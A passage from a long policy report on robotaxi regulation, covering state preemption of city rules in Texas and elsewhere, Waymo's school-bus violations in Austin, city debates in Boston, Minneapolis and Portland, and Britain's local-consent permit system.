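Some states restrict cities less. A Kentucky law bars rules that treat driverless vehicles differently from other vehicles but leaves cities their ordinary powers over streets. ALEC, a group that drafts conservative model bills for states, takes a similar approach in its *Driving Automation System Uniformity Act*. Under the *Michigan Vehicle Code* (2016), the state's ban on local fees and rules for robotaxi networks expires at the end of 2027.

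Including Florida and Georgia, at least six states had statutes limiting city rules on driverless cars in 2026. The full count is probably higher, because NACTO named Florida and Texas only as examples of full preemption in its February 2026 guide.

### The Texas permit

Since May 28, 2026, a company has needed a state permit to carry passengers or goods in Texas without a human driver. It must state that its cars can obey traffic law, record data, meet federal standards and stop safely if the system fails, and that they are registered and insured. It must also give the state's public safety department a plan for emergency crews. If the application is complete, the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles "shall approve" it. The department can't refuse a permit because a city objects or because the company has chosen a bad place to operate.

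The permit is free and does not expire. On the first day of enforcement, the state's registry listed 577 Waymo vehicles and 42 Teslas, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo's* (2026).

Taking a permit away is much harder than getting one. Apart from paperwork failures, the department can act only if a vehicle is unsafe and its operation has caused, or is likely to cause, serious bodily injury. It must then give the company a reasonable time to fix the problem, and the company keeps its permit if it certifies a fix. If the company loses its permit, it can ask for a review and then a hearing. If the state doesn't hold the hearing within 60 days of its final decision, the company gets the permit back automatically.

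The public can now file complaints, but TxDMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* warns that the department is unlikely to act on cases below the serious-injury standard, which include noise and most blocked streets.

California's regulator ordered Waymo off freeways within a week of the Route 101 incident. Texas would first have given the company time to correct the fault. *Waymo temporarily suspends driverless freeway rides in all markets* (Weaver, 2026) reports that Austin still lost its freeway rides, after a decision by an agency that answers to Californians.

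### School buses in Austin

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to load or unload children. Between August 19 and November 14, 2025, bus cameras in Austin recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*.

On November 20, the school district's lawyers wrote to Waymo that its cars were committing 1.5 violations a week (Austin ISD, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066*, 2025). Five violations had come after November 5, when Waymo assured the district that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

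The district's police chief, Wayne Sneed, said Waymo "respectfully declined to stop operating", according to WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025). The company had finished a software fix on November 17 and filed a recall in December. It said the fix made its cars better than human drivers around school buses.

By mid-January 2026 the district had counted 24 violations, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Violations continued at a slower pace than in the fall, with five more in two months that included the winter holidays.

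Waymo may still be right about human drivers. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) gives a survey-based estimate that human drivers illegally pass school buses 42 million times a year nationwide. On January 12, a Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. Four other cars then passed the bus. The software prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car drove past, and the car behind followed.

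That account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's. But one company can change how its whole fleet behaves, while a school district can't correct thousands of separate drivers at once.

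Austin's authorities could do little beyond issuing tickets. Under a city ordinance, notices for violations recorded by school bus cameras were mailed to Waymo as the registered owner. Neither the school district nor the city council could order the cars off the road during school hours. The state could not enforce its permit rules until late May, so the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles had no permit to suspend that winter.

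Federal agencies took the main action. NHTSA had opened an investigation in October 2025 after a similar case in Atlanta. The NTSB began its own in January and later added another Austin violation, from March 25. It is also reviewing cases of cars driving past lowered railroad crossing arms or the wrong way on a university campus, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026). The NTSB can recommend changes but can't impose them.

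On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency has not disclosed the total number of incidents. If it counted all 19 of Austin's early cases, it must also have counted at least 20 later ones.

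Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). That is encouraging, though schools were closed for part of that time.

The district's request would have removed Waymo's cars for about eight hours of each school day, and many riders would have switched to human drivers, who also pass buses. A council with power over the fleet might reasonably have refused for those reasons, or chosen something narrower, such as keeping the cars off streets with scheduled bus stops, but under Texas law nobody in Austin could make that choice.

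### What a preempted city can still do

A preempted city can still enforce rules that apply to every vehicle. Popa (2026) found in *Waymo keeps parking in tow-away zones in Austin* that by July 2026 the city had fined Waymo $9,325 for parking violations, including 64 in tow-away zones. That is about $16 for each Waymo car on the state registry, too little to be much of a deterrent. The tickets are more useful as a record of where the software repeats the same mistake.

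Cities also decide where any vehicle may stop and which streets to close for construction or a festival. *Can Texas Cities Ban Robotaxis?*, a law firm's guide (Reyes, 2026), advises that such rules must apply generally and not single out driverless cars. NACTO recommends giving construction crews and event organizers instructions for marking closures in a way that robotaxi software can read.

The guide also advises cities to appoint one official to deal with the companies and to bring police and firefighters into a working group. Companies have trained emergency crews to handle their cars, but this will get harder as more companies arrive with different procedures. Cities mostly pay for the work from general funds, and Texas cities can't recover the cost through a tax on rides.

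Most of these measures, like Austin's log of incidents, depend on the company's cooperation. The school district could not get that cooperation once it asked for something that would have meant fewer rides for Waymo.

### Nashville and Philadelphia

Nashville got no notice that driverless cars were coming. Diana Alarcon, the city's transportation director, learned about them from a local newspaper and saw them on the road the next day. She described this in January 2024 in Route Fifty's *City officials plead for more say in how AVs are deployed*. Cruise, which General Motors later closed, had mapped the city for months and could have started carrying passengers without telling her department.

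Alarcon's main concern was downtown, where buses, scooters, delivery trucks and crowds compete for space on a few blocks around the bars of Lower Broadway. The article reported that the city could license driverless cars like cabs, but Tennessee's ban on local rules would presumably stop it from using licensing to keep them out.

By June 1, 2026, Waymo's cars had reached Lower Broadway, where a photograph in International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) shows one carrying visitors that day. In March, the legislature had passed a bill creating a process for police to ticket driverless cars for traffic violations, according to Legilist's *SB 2253* (2026). The bill gave the city no power to set terms for the service.

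Philadelphia's council was in a similar position when it held a hearing on driverless cars on May 12, 2026. About 100 people rallied outside, many of them worried about driving jobs. Jim Harrity, who chaired the hearing, acknowledged that the city could not stop the cars because Pennsylvania controls driverless vehicle policy. Waymo sent a written statement but no one to answer questions, which angered many members, according to WHYY's *Philadelphia officials question city's lack of power over driverless cars* (2026).

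A company that needed the council's approval would probably have attended. Preemption removes the council's veto and also weakens consultation, because a company has less reason to listen to people who can't refuse it permission.

### The case for one rule

The industry's objection to differing city rules in California also applies in Texas. A rider going from Dallas to Fort Worth on Interstate 30 passes through Grand Prairie and Arlington. The strictest of the four cities could limit service in the other three, whose residents do not elect its council.

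Delay also means more injuries. Suppose a city keeps out a fleet that would have driven 10 million miles a year. If the fleet would have matched Waymo's injury record and replaced human driving mile for mile, keeping it out would lead to about 30 more injury crashes a year. Even if all the fleet's empty miles were extra traffic, the difference would be about 15. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, has cited an older forecast that widespread use of driverless cars could save roughly 9,900 American lives a year.

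The people who would avoid those crashes don't know they would benefit, so they don't come to hearings, while taxi drivers and unions come because they know what they could lose. A council may hear far more about jobs than about injuries, and so protect existing businesses at the expense of everyone else on the road. Philadelphia's hearing gives this worry some support. Uber also has an interest in the outcome, and Axios reported that it has pushed for laws requiring networks that mix robotaxis with human drivers, which would help it compete with Waymo.

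But companies can influence states too, and persuading one legislature is easier than persuading dozens of councils. Alarcon complained that the companies get laws passed at the state and federal levels while cities deal with the problems. The risk of capture is a reason to look at who wrote a rule, whichever government adopted it.

The other two arguments are strongest for rules about the car itself. Arlington and Dallas have little reason to test separately whether the same software can brake for a pedestrian. Will Carry, a New York City transportation official, suggested to Route Fifty that the federal government could certify cars as ready for the hardest city streets. Companies would then have one test to pass, but certification would not determine where the cars may wait on a crowded night.

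### What a single rule misses

Cities know things about their streets that a state agency may not, and their involvement can improve a service as well as restrict it. When Seattle hosted baseball's All-Star Game and Taylor Swift concerts, scooter companies planned with the city and placed large numbers of scooters in advance, while ride-hail cars got stuck in traffic. Francisca Stefan of the city's transportation department cited this as a reason for driverless car companies to work with cities.

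Accountability is another problem. Stephanie Dock of Washington's transportation department pointed out that when something goes wrong on a street, people call their council member, not "some far-off federal agency". In Austin or Philadelphia, the council member can pass on the complaint but can't change the rule. Voters can still replace their state legislators, but only about 3 percent of Texans live in Austin, and most legislators have no constituents who ride the city's school buses.

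This matters most when many people benefit and a few bear the harm. People across Texas may gain from predictable rules, while the children at a few bus stops bear the risk if those rules have gaps. Ardary (2026), in *Poll*, reported that Texans support the idea of self-driving vehicles but want stronger safety standards and more accountability from the companies.

Kentucky avoids some of these problems by letting cities manage their streets but not discriminate against driverless cars. That should prevent a council from banning them to protect taxi drivers. But such a law works badly when the fault is specific to driverless cars. Under a law like that, Austin could have closed a street to all traffic while children boarded a bus, but a rule for only the fleet with the software problem would have discriminated against it.

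A better division of authority would let the state decide whether a car may drive at all and let cities set narrow conditions for particular places. A state agency could strike down conditions that amount to a ban. An expiry date like Michigan's would also help. A legislature that bans local rules before the cars arrive has as little evidence as a city that bans the cars, so both should have to reconsider once they know more.

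### Wheelchair access and the ride-hailing precedent

States had preempted local rules for Uber and Lyft in much the same way. Ohio and Georgia passed ride-hailing laws in 2015, and Florida did in 2017. Georgia's law "fully occupies and preempts the entire field". Some cities had tried to require wheelchair-accessible vehicles or charge fees to pay for them. The state laws stopped cities from doing so, and the Florida and Ohio laws contained no such requirement of their own.

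Wheelchair Travel's *Autonomous Taxis Won't Be Accessible With Laws Like These* reports that neither Florida nor Ohio has wheelchair-accessible Uber or Lyft service. The article, by a disability advocate, also argues that the companies drove many traditional taxis out of business, including accessible ones. Preemption took authority away from the local governments that were trying to act, though it may not be the only cause of the lack of accessible service. Cities might never have passed strong requirements, and accessible vans are expensive to run.

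The pattern is repeating with robotaxis. Waymo's driverless cars can't carry passengers who need to stay in their wheelchairs. The company offers accessible vans with human drivers in San Francisco, but it launched in Atlanta without an equivalent. California's cities don't issue robotaxi permits either, so state control alone can't explain the difference. The risk is greater when a state bars local requirements and sets none of its own.

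Texas came close to doing this in 2025. It placed robotaxi companies under its ride-hailing law but exempted them from that law's accessibility pilot program. A Missouri bill would have barred cities from setting any requirements for robotaxis and did not mention accessibility. The state House passed it 96 to 48, but it later failed. Driverless car bills also failed in several other states, including Oregon.

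### Bills in Congress

Congress could replace the state rules with a national one. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would limit state legislatures as well as cities by overriding their rules that prohibit driverless passenger vehicles. It could therefore allow these vehicles in states that still require a human in the car.

In the spring, the House committee working on a large transportation bill left the act out but included a provision on driverless trucks that would let a federal agency override state laws stricter than its own rules. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* judged in August that a law on passenger vehicles was unlikely in the current session, partly because neither party had settled its position on jobs or preemption. Congress has passed neither measure, and any bill still pending when the session ends in early January 2027 will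 lapse.

NHTSA is meanwhile paying for a three-year, $5 million project to develop performance standards for driverless cars. The agency wants the project to support a single national standard and end the "patchwork" of rules. The project can give states a common test to adopt, but only Congress can require states to give up their own rules.

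## Boston, Minneapolis and Portland: cities that still had a choice

Boston, Minneapolis and Portland, Oregon, debated robotaxi rules before their states had settled whether cities could make any. Waymo had sent cars to all three, with people behind the wheel, but had not opened a service. The councils, unlike Austin's, could therefore argue about whether they wanted the cars at all. They may lose that freedom, since Pickar (2026) reports in *Portland moves to regulate robotaxis* that more than 16 states had already overridden city rules by July 2026.

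### Boston's study and its named unions

Two at-large councilors, Henry Santana and Erin Murphy, proposed Boston's ordinance in July 2025. According to Reason's *Union-Backed Boston Ordinance Would Require Drivers in Driverless Waymos* (2025), it would bar companies from running a commercial service until an advisory board had studied the effects on traffic and jobs. The board would consist of city officials and union representatives, including the App Drivers Union, the Greater Boston Labor Council, the Teamsters and the local United Food and Commercial Workers. It would advise the mayor on whether to allow driverless cars. The mayor could then create permits, but each would have to require a human safety operator in the car.

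The study could thus have led the mayor to keep robotaxis out. But even if the board had found driverless cars safe and harmless to workers, the council would have had to amend its ordinance before robotaxis could run without an operator.

The council sent the proposal to a committee on August 6, 2025, according to the City of Boston's *City Council Committee On Government Operations Hearing On Docket #1432*. Councilors heard testimony on October 28 but did not vote, as Cristantiello (2025) reported in *‘Attack on our way of life’*. As of early December 2026, the council appears not to have voted on the ordinance.

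Massachusetts already requires a human in the car, so Boston's operator rule would matter mainly if the state dropped its requirement. In 2026, legislative committees sent bills on both sides to further study, which usually ends a bill's chances for the session. The Massachusetts Legislature's *House No. 5326* (2026) sent a bill on driverless cars to study in April, and its *Senate No. 3245* (2026) sent a bill requiring a human operator to study in July.

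The unions had more success with the governor. Her office had planned to legalize driverless ride services through an economic development bill, but dropped the provision after labor leaders met Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary. *Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) attributes this account to the Boston Globe. According to MASSterList, Paley was an early investor in Cruise and had seemed enthusiastic about driverless cars. For now, the state's inaction gives the unions most of what they wanted from the council.

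### Minneapolis passes a rule and the mayor vetoes it

In early 2026, Minnesota's legislature considered a bill that would have barred local licenses, permits and fees for driverless vehicles, according to the Minnesota House Research Department's *H.F. 3513*. The City of Minneapolis (2026) wrote to lawmakers in March to oppose that provision. Both parties wanted statewide rules but disagreed about safety and the effect on the local economy, and no bill passed.

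That left the law unclear. Some council members thought nothing stopped a company from starting a driverless service, but state senator Scott Dibble thought state law already did, because Minnesota's driving laws are written for cars with drivers. If he is right, a city rule requiring a driver adds little until the state changes those laws.

On October 1, 2026, the Minneapolis City Council passed a driverless vehicle ordinance that would have required companies to get a city license and put a licensed driver, paid at least the minimum wage, in the driver's seat starting in October 2027. Mayor Jacob Frey vetoed it. The council needed nine votes to override the veto. On October 15, seven members voted to override and five voted against, according to CBS News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayor's veto on driverless vehicle ordinance*.

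Supporters wanted to protect the city's thousands of ride-hail drivers. Robin Wonsley, one of the ordinance's authors, also argued that the delay until 2027 would let the council adjust the rules as it learned more. But the council expected a staff report on safety and job losses in October. It would have lost little by waiting a few weeks for that evidence, since the rule would not have applied for a year.

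Frey's office called the ordinance "a back door ban" that would tempt the state to preempt the city, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (2026). Frey wanted the state to take the lead. The bill the city had opposed in March shows that some lawmakers were ready to do that even without the ordinance, but an ordinance that looked like a ban could have strengthened their argument.

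After the override failed, Wonsley promised to try again, according to MPR News' *Minneapolis City Council fails to override mayoral veto of autonomous rideshare rules* (2026). That same week, neighboring St. Paul told its planning commission to study driverless vehicles and suggest rules on safety, data sharing and worker protections.

### Portland tries to act before the legislature

Oregon's House Bill 4085, which failed, would have created a state permit for robotaxis and taken away most of cities' power over them. None of its eight sponsors represented voters in Portland, where Waymo hoped to operate, according to BikePortland's *City Council cold on robotaxi bill as lawmakers set vote*. Portland's transportation bureau saw promise in the cars but opposed the bill and asked lawmakers to wait until 2027.

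In July 2026 a Portland council committee discussed how to update the city's 2018 permit rules. Members considered caps on fleet size, limits on where cars may stop, data sharing, a per-mile fee and a fee to retrain drivers. One member, Sameer Kanal, preferred a ban, which he said would take six words: "all vehicles require a human driver".

The committee wanted rules in place before the legislature met in 2027 and planned to take them to the full council in the fall. The council does not appear to have voted on them by early December.

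A new state law can cancel existing city rules as easily as it can forbid new ones, so acting early would not by itself have protected a city's rules. It might still help cities bargain with state lawmakers. HB 4085 would have let a city charge robotaxi companies new fees if it already charged ride-hail companies, so at least one group of lawmakers was willing to build on existing city fees.

The Washington, D.C., bill is the most favorable to the industry among these proposals because it would allow cars with no human inside. It would split the revenue from the mileage tax described earlier between a fund for drivers and the transit agency. Company witnesses generally supported the bill at a July hearing but objected to the tax and the cap on vehicles, the Eno Center for Transportation reported.

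### Why a required operator works as a ban

Waymo enters a city in stages. People first drive the cars to map the streets, and then the software drives with a safety operator watching. After that, employees ride with nobody at the wheel, and finally customers do. A rule that permanently requires a safety operator stops the company at the second stage.

It would probably go no further because of the cost. If an operator costs $20 an hour and a car works around the clock, the operator adds $480 a day. At about 39 rides a day, the number Waymo's Bay Area cars give, that is about $12 a ride. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes more than four full-time workers per car. An Uber fare also has to cover a driver, but that driver brings an ordinary car. The robotaxi company would have the same labor cost and would also have to pay for a car full of expensive sensors.

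Waymo's Matthew Walsh called Boston's proposal "an unprecedented ban", which fairly describes its effect on a commercial driverless service. A temporary rule is different, because a company may accept the cost of safety operators for a year to gain experience. Tesla put safety operators in the passenger seats of its first robotaxis in Austin, according to Bloomberg News' *Boston Weighs Clampdown on Robotaxis in Threat to Waymo* (2025).

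### Does the operator protect safety or jobs?

An operator in the car could prevent some of the harms that San Francisco and Austin have recorded, by moving the car out of a fire engine's way, following a police officer's hand signals or stopping for a school bus. Abby O'Brien, a paramedic and Teamsters member, told Boston's council that a frozen robotaxi could delay lifesaving care. When a Waymo robotaxi stopped an ambulance during San Francisco's power cut, an operator could probably have moved the car much sooner than the company did.

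The argument is weaker for crashes. Someone watching software that rarely makes a mistake tends to stop paying attention, as Uber's operator did before the fatal crash in Arizona. Waymo achieved its low injury rate without anyone at the wheel, so an operator would have fewer crashes to prevent. If the rule keeps the fleet out, many people who would have used it will travel in human-driven cars instead, which crash more. A permanent rule would therefore prevent blocked streets but probably allow more injuries.

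A human operator makes most sense in conditions the cars cannot yet handle reliably. At Boston's first hearing, in July 2025, Waymo's David Margines admitted that the company had not yet vetted its technology for snow, GBH reported. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, the city's chief of streets, worried about cars that drive "like a confused out-of-state tourist". By February 2026 the company was testing in some of the country's snowiest cities (Waymo, 2026). Requiring operators for a first Boston winter would be easy to defend, but the proposed ordinance would have kept requiring them no matter how well the cars drove.

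That suggests jobs were the main reason for the rule. Santana said he wanted to protect jobs from a "robotaxi takeover". Minneapolis's wage requirement also has little to do with safety. Protecting workers is a legitimate aim for a council, but the operator rule is a poor way to do it. It would create few monitoring jobs, because companies would have little reason to run the service, and it would help existing drivers only by denying everyone else robotaxis.

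The D.C. tax would do less damage to the service. Waymo's cars in California average 6.6 miles a ride, including empty miles. At 15 cents a mile, the tax on a car giving 39 rides a day would be about $39 a day. The operator in the earlier example costs roughly twelve times as much.

But the tax would also do much less for drivers. It would raise about $14,000 per car each year. If each car replaced four full-time drivers, each driver's share would be about $3,500 before the transit agency took its part. Mitch Green, a Portland councilor who supports retraining fees, said the fees needed to deal with the lost work "are going to be large".

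### Lost fares and lost sleep

Economists usually treat lost work differently from noise. Nobody gains the sleep a neighbor loses when a depot wakes her. But if a rider chooses a robotaxi over an Uber, the fare the driver loses goes to another seller, and the rider gets a trip she prefers. The driver's loss is a pecuniary externality, an effect that reaches people through prices and sales. A new restaurant takes customers from the old one across the street in the same way, and few people think the old one should be able to block it from opening.

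That is a good reason not to add every lost fare to the social cost of robotaxis, but the loss still matters to whoever bears it. A driver who can no longer pay the rent may be far worse off than a neighbor who hears reversing cars, and the people who gain from cheaper or safer rides may never have to help him. Lost work should therefore count when judging who bears the burdens, even if it is a weak reason for keeping a better service out.

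The two harms also need different remedies. A company can make a depot quieter or move it, but changing routes or parking lots won't restore the fares drivers lose. The choices there are to slow the fleet's growth or help drivers with money and training.

The loss could be large. Massachusetts recorded 91 million ride-hail trips in its 2024 data, and more than 40 percent of them, or about 100,000 a day, began in Boston. At the Bay Area rate of 39 rides per car per day, about 2,600 robotaxis could carry that many passengers, though a real fleet would need more for the busiest hours. Waymo already has about 4,000 cars nationwide.

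There is little evidence of how robotaxis have affected drivers so far. Landymore (2026) reports in *Uber Drivers Say Waymo Robotaxis Are Driving Down Their Pay* that a union in Atlanta says Waymo is lowering its members' pay. Pay also depends on how many people drive and what the apps offer them, so the union's account can't establish how much of any drop is due to robotaxis.

Little is known about where the drivers live. The App Drivers Union represents more than 70,000 gig workers across Massachusetts, but that figure doesn't show how many live in Boston. Neither Boston nor Minneapolis seems to have published a map of its drivers' homes.

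Such a map would help show whether lost work is concentrated in certain neighborhoods. Abdurshad Mohammed, who drives for Uber and Lyft, told the Minneapolis council that his earnings go to groceries, gas, rent and local businesses. If many drivers live in the same few neighborhoods, those neighborhoods could lose a lot of spending even if no robotaxi ever goes there. But some people who drive in Boston live in other towns, so they can't vote for Boston's council even though they have a stake in its decision.

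### Who came to the hearings

Drivers' unions were the best organized. Hundreds of people attended their rally before Boston's October 2025 hearing, and dozens of union drivers filled the council chamber, according to Boston 25 News. The unions continued their campaign a year later in neighboring Cambridge, where several groups warned a committee about the economic and safety risks of robotaxis, Petersen (2026) reported in *Drivers' unions rally against Waymo*.

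Waymo sent staff to both Boston hearings, although it later skipped the one in Philadelphia, where the council could not refuse it.

Disabled speakers disagreed with one another, largely because their disabilities differ. Blind people can use a Waymo as it is, and many want to because human drivers turn them away. Justin Salisbury, who is blind, told the Minneapolis council that drivers sometimes suddenly cancel his rides and that poor transportation keeps disabled people out of work. In Boston, Carl Richardson, who coordinates disability access at the Massachusetts State House, answered the unions by asking, "Do you know how many jobs I've turned down because I can't get there?"

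Cassie Wilson, who uses a wheelchair and works for the nonprofit 1000 Friends of Oregon, told Oregon lawmakers that robotaxis were "just another transportation service that people like me cannot actually use". HB 4085 did not require accessible vehicles. Jeffrey Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transportation agency until 2024, testified that robotaxis were weakening the regulated taxis that disabled people there had relied on. Robotaxis could therefore leave wheelchair users worse off than before.

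Both groups can be right. A city could help one without hurting the other by allowing the cars and requiring companies to provide or pay for enough wheelchair-accessible vehicles. An operator rule would take the service away from Salisbury without giving Wilson one she can use. Drivers had a better point when they said that some passengers need a person's help. Alfred Potter, a ride-hail driver, told Boston's council that he had found a toilet for a 90-year-old passenger who needed one halfway home from the hospital.

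Minnesota's street advocates are also divided over driverless cars. BikeMN, a cyclists' group, supports a cautious, gradual introduction if the cars become "the best vehicle operators on the road". It also says it takes seriously the discrimination that disabled riders have described. Our Streets, based in Minneapolis, opposes commercial fleets because it thinks they would make the city depend even more on cars. Safer software would address much of BikeMN's concern but would do little about car dependence.

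The number of speakers on each side is a poor guide to public opinion. The record for HB 4085's first hearing lists 60 people against the bill and 14 for it. Sharon Durkan, a Boston councilor, mentioned late-shift workers in her district who finish after public transportation has stopped. They might gain as much as anyone, but no organization seems to have spoken for them.

### Whose consent a council vote gives

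A council vote can reasonably authorize a fleet for a whole city, but it doesn't show that the most affected neighborhoods agree, particularly when nobody knows which ones they will be. Waymo had not opened a service in any of the three cities, so few residents could have known that they might live beside a depot. There is almost nothing about charging lots in accounts of the hearings, which focus on jobs, crashes and disabled riders.

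The Minneapolis result doesn't clearly show what the city wanted, because both sides could claim to speak for residents. Most of the council wanted an operator in every car. Frey, whom the whole city elects, did not, and five members were enough to sustain his veto. Neither the ordinance nor the veto would have given people beside a future depot any say over its hours or lights.

Bringing in more groups would not fully solve this. In 2023 Frey vetoed an ordinance on drivers' pay and promised to write a new one with drivers, unions, business associations, disability advocates, Uber and Lyft, according to Sahan Journal. Everyone on that broad list already had an organization or an official role. The future neighbors of a depot have neither, because they have no reason to think of themselves as a group until a company picks a lot. A city that wants their views has to ask again once the lot is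 picked, before it grants the permit.

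## Britain, Germany and Japan: local approval written into national law

American cities mostly depend on their states for any say over robotaxis. National law in Britain, Germany and Japan sets out who approves a driverless service and what part local government plays in the decision. London's transport authority can stop a robotaxi company from getting a permit, while a Japanese mayor can only give an opinion.

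### Who must consent in Britain

Part 5 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* created a national permit for driverless passenger services and for trials that aim to develop them. In England, the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA) handles applications on behalf of the transport secretary, and companies have been able to apply since May 15, 2026. A permit holder doesn't need the taxi, minicab or bus licenses that would otherwise apply.

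Local bodies get their main power from section 85, which covers any service that would need a taxi or private hire license if a person were driving. (A private hire vehicle, or minicab, is a car that passengers book in advance.) The government cannot grant a permit for such a service without the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it may run. That authority is Transport for London (TfL), the mayor's transport agency, in London and usually the local council elsewhere in England. Section 86 gives public bodies that run bus franchises a similar power over bus-like services.

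The authority has six weeks to answer, counting the day of the request. If it misses the deadline or refuses without giving written reasons, the law treats it as having consented. This rule stops a council from blocking a service by doing nothing, but a council with few staff could lose its veto by accident.

A refusal with written reasons ends the application, and the Act doesn't limit what the reasons may be. The government's guidance for local authorities, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), suggests considering local transport plans, the number of vehicles, their hours, and what the vehicles do between trips, including "empty cruising", parking and charging. Authorities don't have to judge whether the car can drive safely, because a national agency does that. A company has no specific right of appeal against a refusal, though it could presumably ask a court to review an unreasonable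 one.

Other local bodies have a weaker role. Under section 87, the government must consult traffic authorities and emergency services that it thinks the permit would substantially affect. London's boroughs, which manage most of the city's local streets, are traffic authorities. *Automated passenger services permitting in London* (Connick, 2026), a letter from a transport department official, describes TfL and the boroughs together as having "a formal role to consider local impacts and suitability". That wording obscures the fact that the boroughs, unlike TfL, can't stop a permit.

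Connick explained that the government kept the permit itself at the national level for consistency and expertise, as official law reform bodies had recommended. He saw no plans to change this.

### How a yes-or-no answer can produce conditions

An authority can only grant or refuse consent, so it has to negotiate any conditions before the formal request arrives. Suppose TfL doesn't want empty robotaxis waiting on residential streets at night. It can warn the company that it will refuse consent unless the application rules this out. If the company agrees, DVSA can write the limit into the permit. A breach could then bring a penalty, whereas an informal promise would be much harder to enforce. If the company doesn't agree, TfL can refuse consent and give this as its reason.

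TfL is more pessimistic about its role. Its strategy director, Christina Calderato, told a committee of the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinizes the mayor, that TfL could not put conditions on a permit. She said it would have "no further ongoing role once vehicles are out on the street" (Wright, 2026, *London, not Whitehall, should be in charge of 'robotaxi' rollout*).

She is right that TfL can't write the conditions itself, but under the government's guidance, a company needs TfL's consent again if it wants to change its permit after launch, for example by adding vehicles. TfL could therefore agree to 50 cars and decide about another 500 after seeing how the first ones perform. In 2023 San Francisco wanted California to tie Waymo's growth to its performance in much the same way, and the state declined.

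TfL has less power over a fleet that causes trouble but doesn't expand. Only DVSA can restrict, suspend or withdraw a permit against the company's wishes. DVSA must notify the consenting authority and consider its comments, but doesn't need its agreement. Permits can last up to five years, although the first ones should run for only about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert. The permit for an early service that went badly would therefore come up for renewal fairly soon.

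### London's first services

The government wanted driverless rides in London by spring 2026, but the first paid service started on September 3 with a person in the driver's seat of every car. Uber runs it with software from Wayve, a British company. Popa (2026, *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*) explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles, so a licensed driver must be ready to take over and is legally responsible for the trip.

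TfL approved up to 15 of these cars for a one-year trial, according to the London Assembly's *Transport Committee responds to TfL approval of supervised robocab service in London* (2026). Uber launched with 12, in a city where its app has about 45,000 other licensed drivers. TfL set the limits on fleet size and duration as a licensing authority, a role it wouldn't have for a service with the new national permit.

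Three groups were planning driverless services in London: Waymo, Uber with Wayve, and the Lyft-owned app Freenow with the Chinese company Baidu. None had formally applied for a permit by mid-October, Wright reported, so TfL had not yet had an application it could veto.

Anonymous sources told the Financial Times that TfL was delaying the companies by not publishing guidelines on consent. Kersley (2026), in *Why driverless taxis aren’t coming to London this year*, found that the causes of the delay were more complicated and included conflict inside TfL and the limits of the technology. Wright adds that the new government under Andy Burnham seemed uneasy about the pace its predecessor had set.

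A company can legally apply without waiting for TfL's guidelines, and TfL would have six weeks to respond once DVSA asked for consent. But a company that doesn't know TfL's terms risks a refusal, so most would rather wait. TfL can therefore cause the kind of delay the six-week deadline was meant to prevent by not publishing its terms, whether or not it intends to. The technology trade group techUK (2026) has called for TfL to approve the services.

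In December 2025 London Mayor Sadiq Khan wrote that consent would depend on whether an application supported his transport strategy, according to Highways News' *London’s mayor says he’ll minimise driverless effect on taxi trade*. The strategy favors walking, cycling and public transport, so a fleet that drew people off buses could be refused even with an excellent safety record.

TfL's commissioner, Andy Lord, gave the Assembly a different reason for confidence. OnLondon's *‘Robocars’ will have to obey London rules, says TfL chief Andy Lord* reports his argument that driverless cars would have to meet private hire rules and that none could do so at present. But the 2024 Act exempts permit holders from those rules. TfL could still choose to refuse consent because a service fell short of its private hire policy, but the law does not require the company to meet that policy.

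In October 2026 the London Assembly's transport committee reported that it had not heard enough evidence to be persuaded that London should welcome the services. The committee's *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) recommends that the government eventually hand the permit power to TfL. A YouGov survey for the committee found that 42 percent of Londoners opposed the services and 29 percent supported them. Most San Francisco voters also opposed them in 2023, before opinion there changed.

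### Whether TfL can speak for a street

TfL answers to a mayor elected by the whole city, so its consent can show that London's government accepts a fleet, but it is little evidence that the people beside a depot do. The national government's guidance suggests that authorities may want to talk to local groups, but they have no duty to. A council outside London may represent a single town, which makes it closer to residents than TfL is, but it still represents far more people than those on one affected street.

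Whose consent a company needs also depends on where its passengers travel. Under section 90, a company provides a service in an area only if it carries passengers there. A company could therefore put its depot in a district just outside London where it offers no rides, and it wouldn't need that district's consent for a permit under Part 5, even if its empty cars drove through the district all night. The government would still have to consult the local traffic authority if it expected substantial effects, and the council might be able to use its planning powers over the depot.

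The consent rule does not cover driverless delivery vehicles because they carry no passengers. Lord confirmed that companies could use them to deliver shopping and food without TfL's approval, according to *Ministers urged to give TfL final say on driverless taxis*. Residents of a busy street might not notice any difference between an empty robotaxi and a delivery car.

### Germany approves an area, not a whole country

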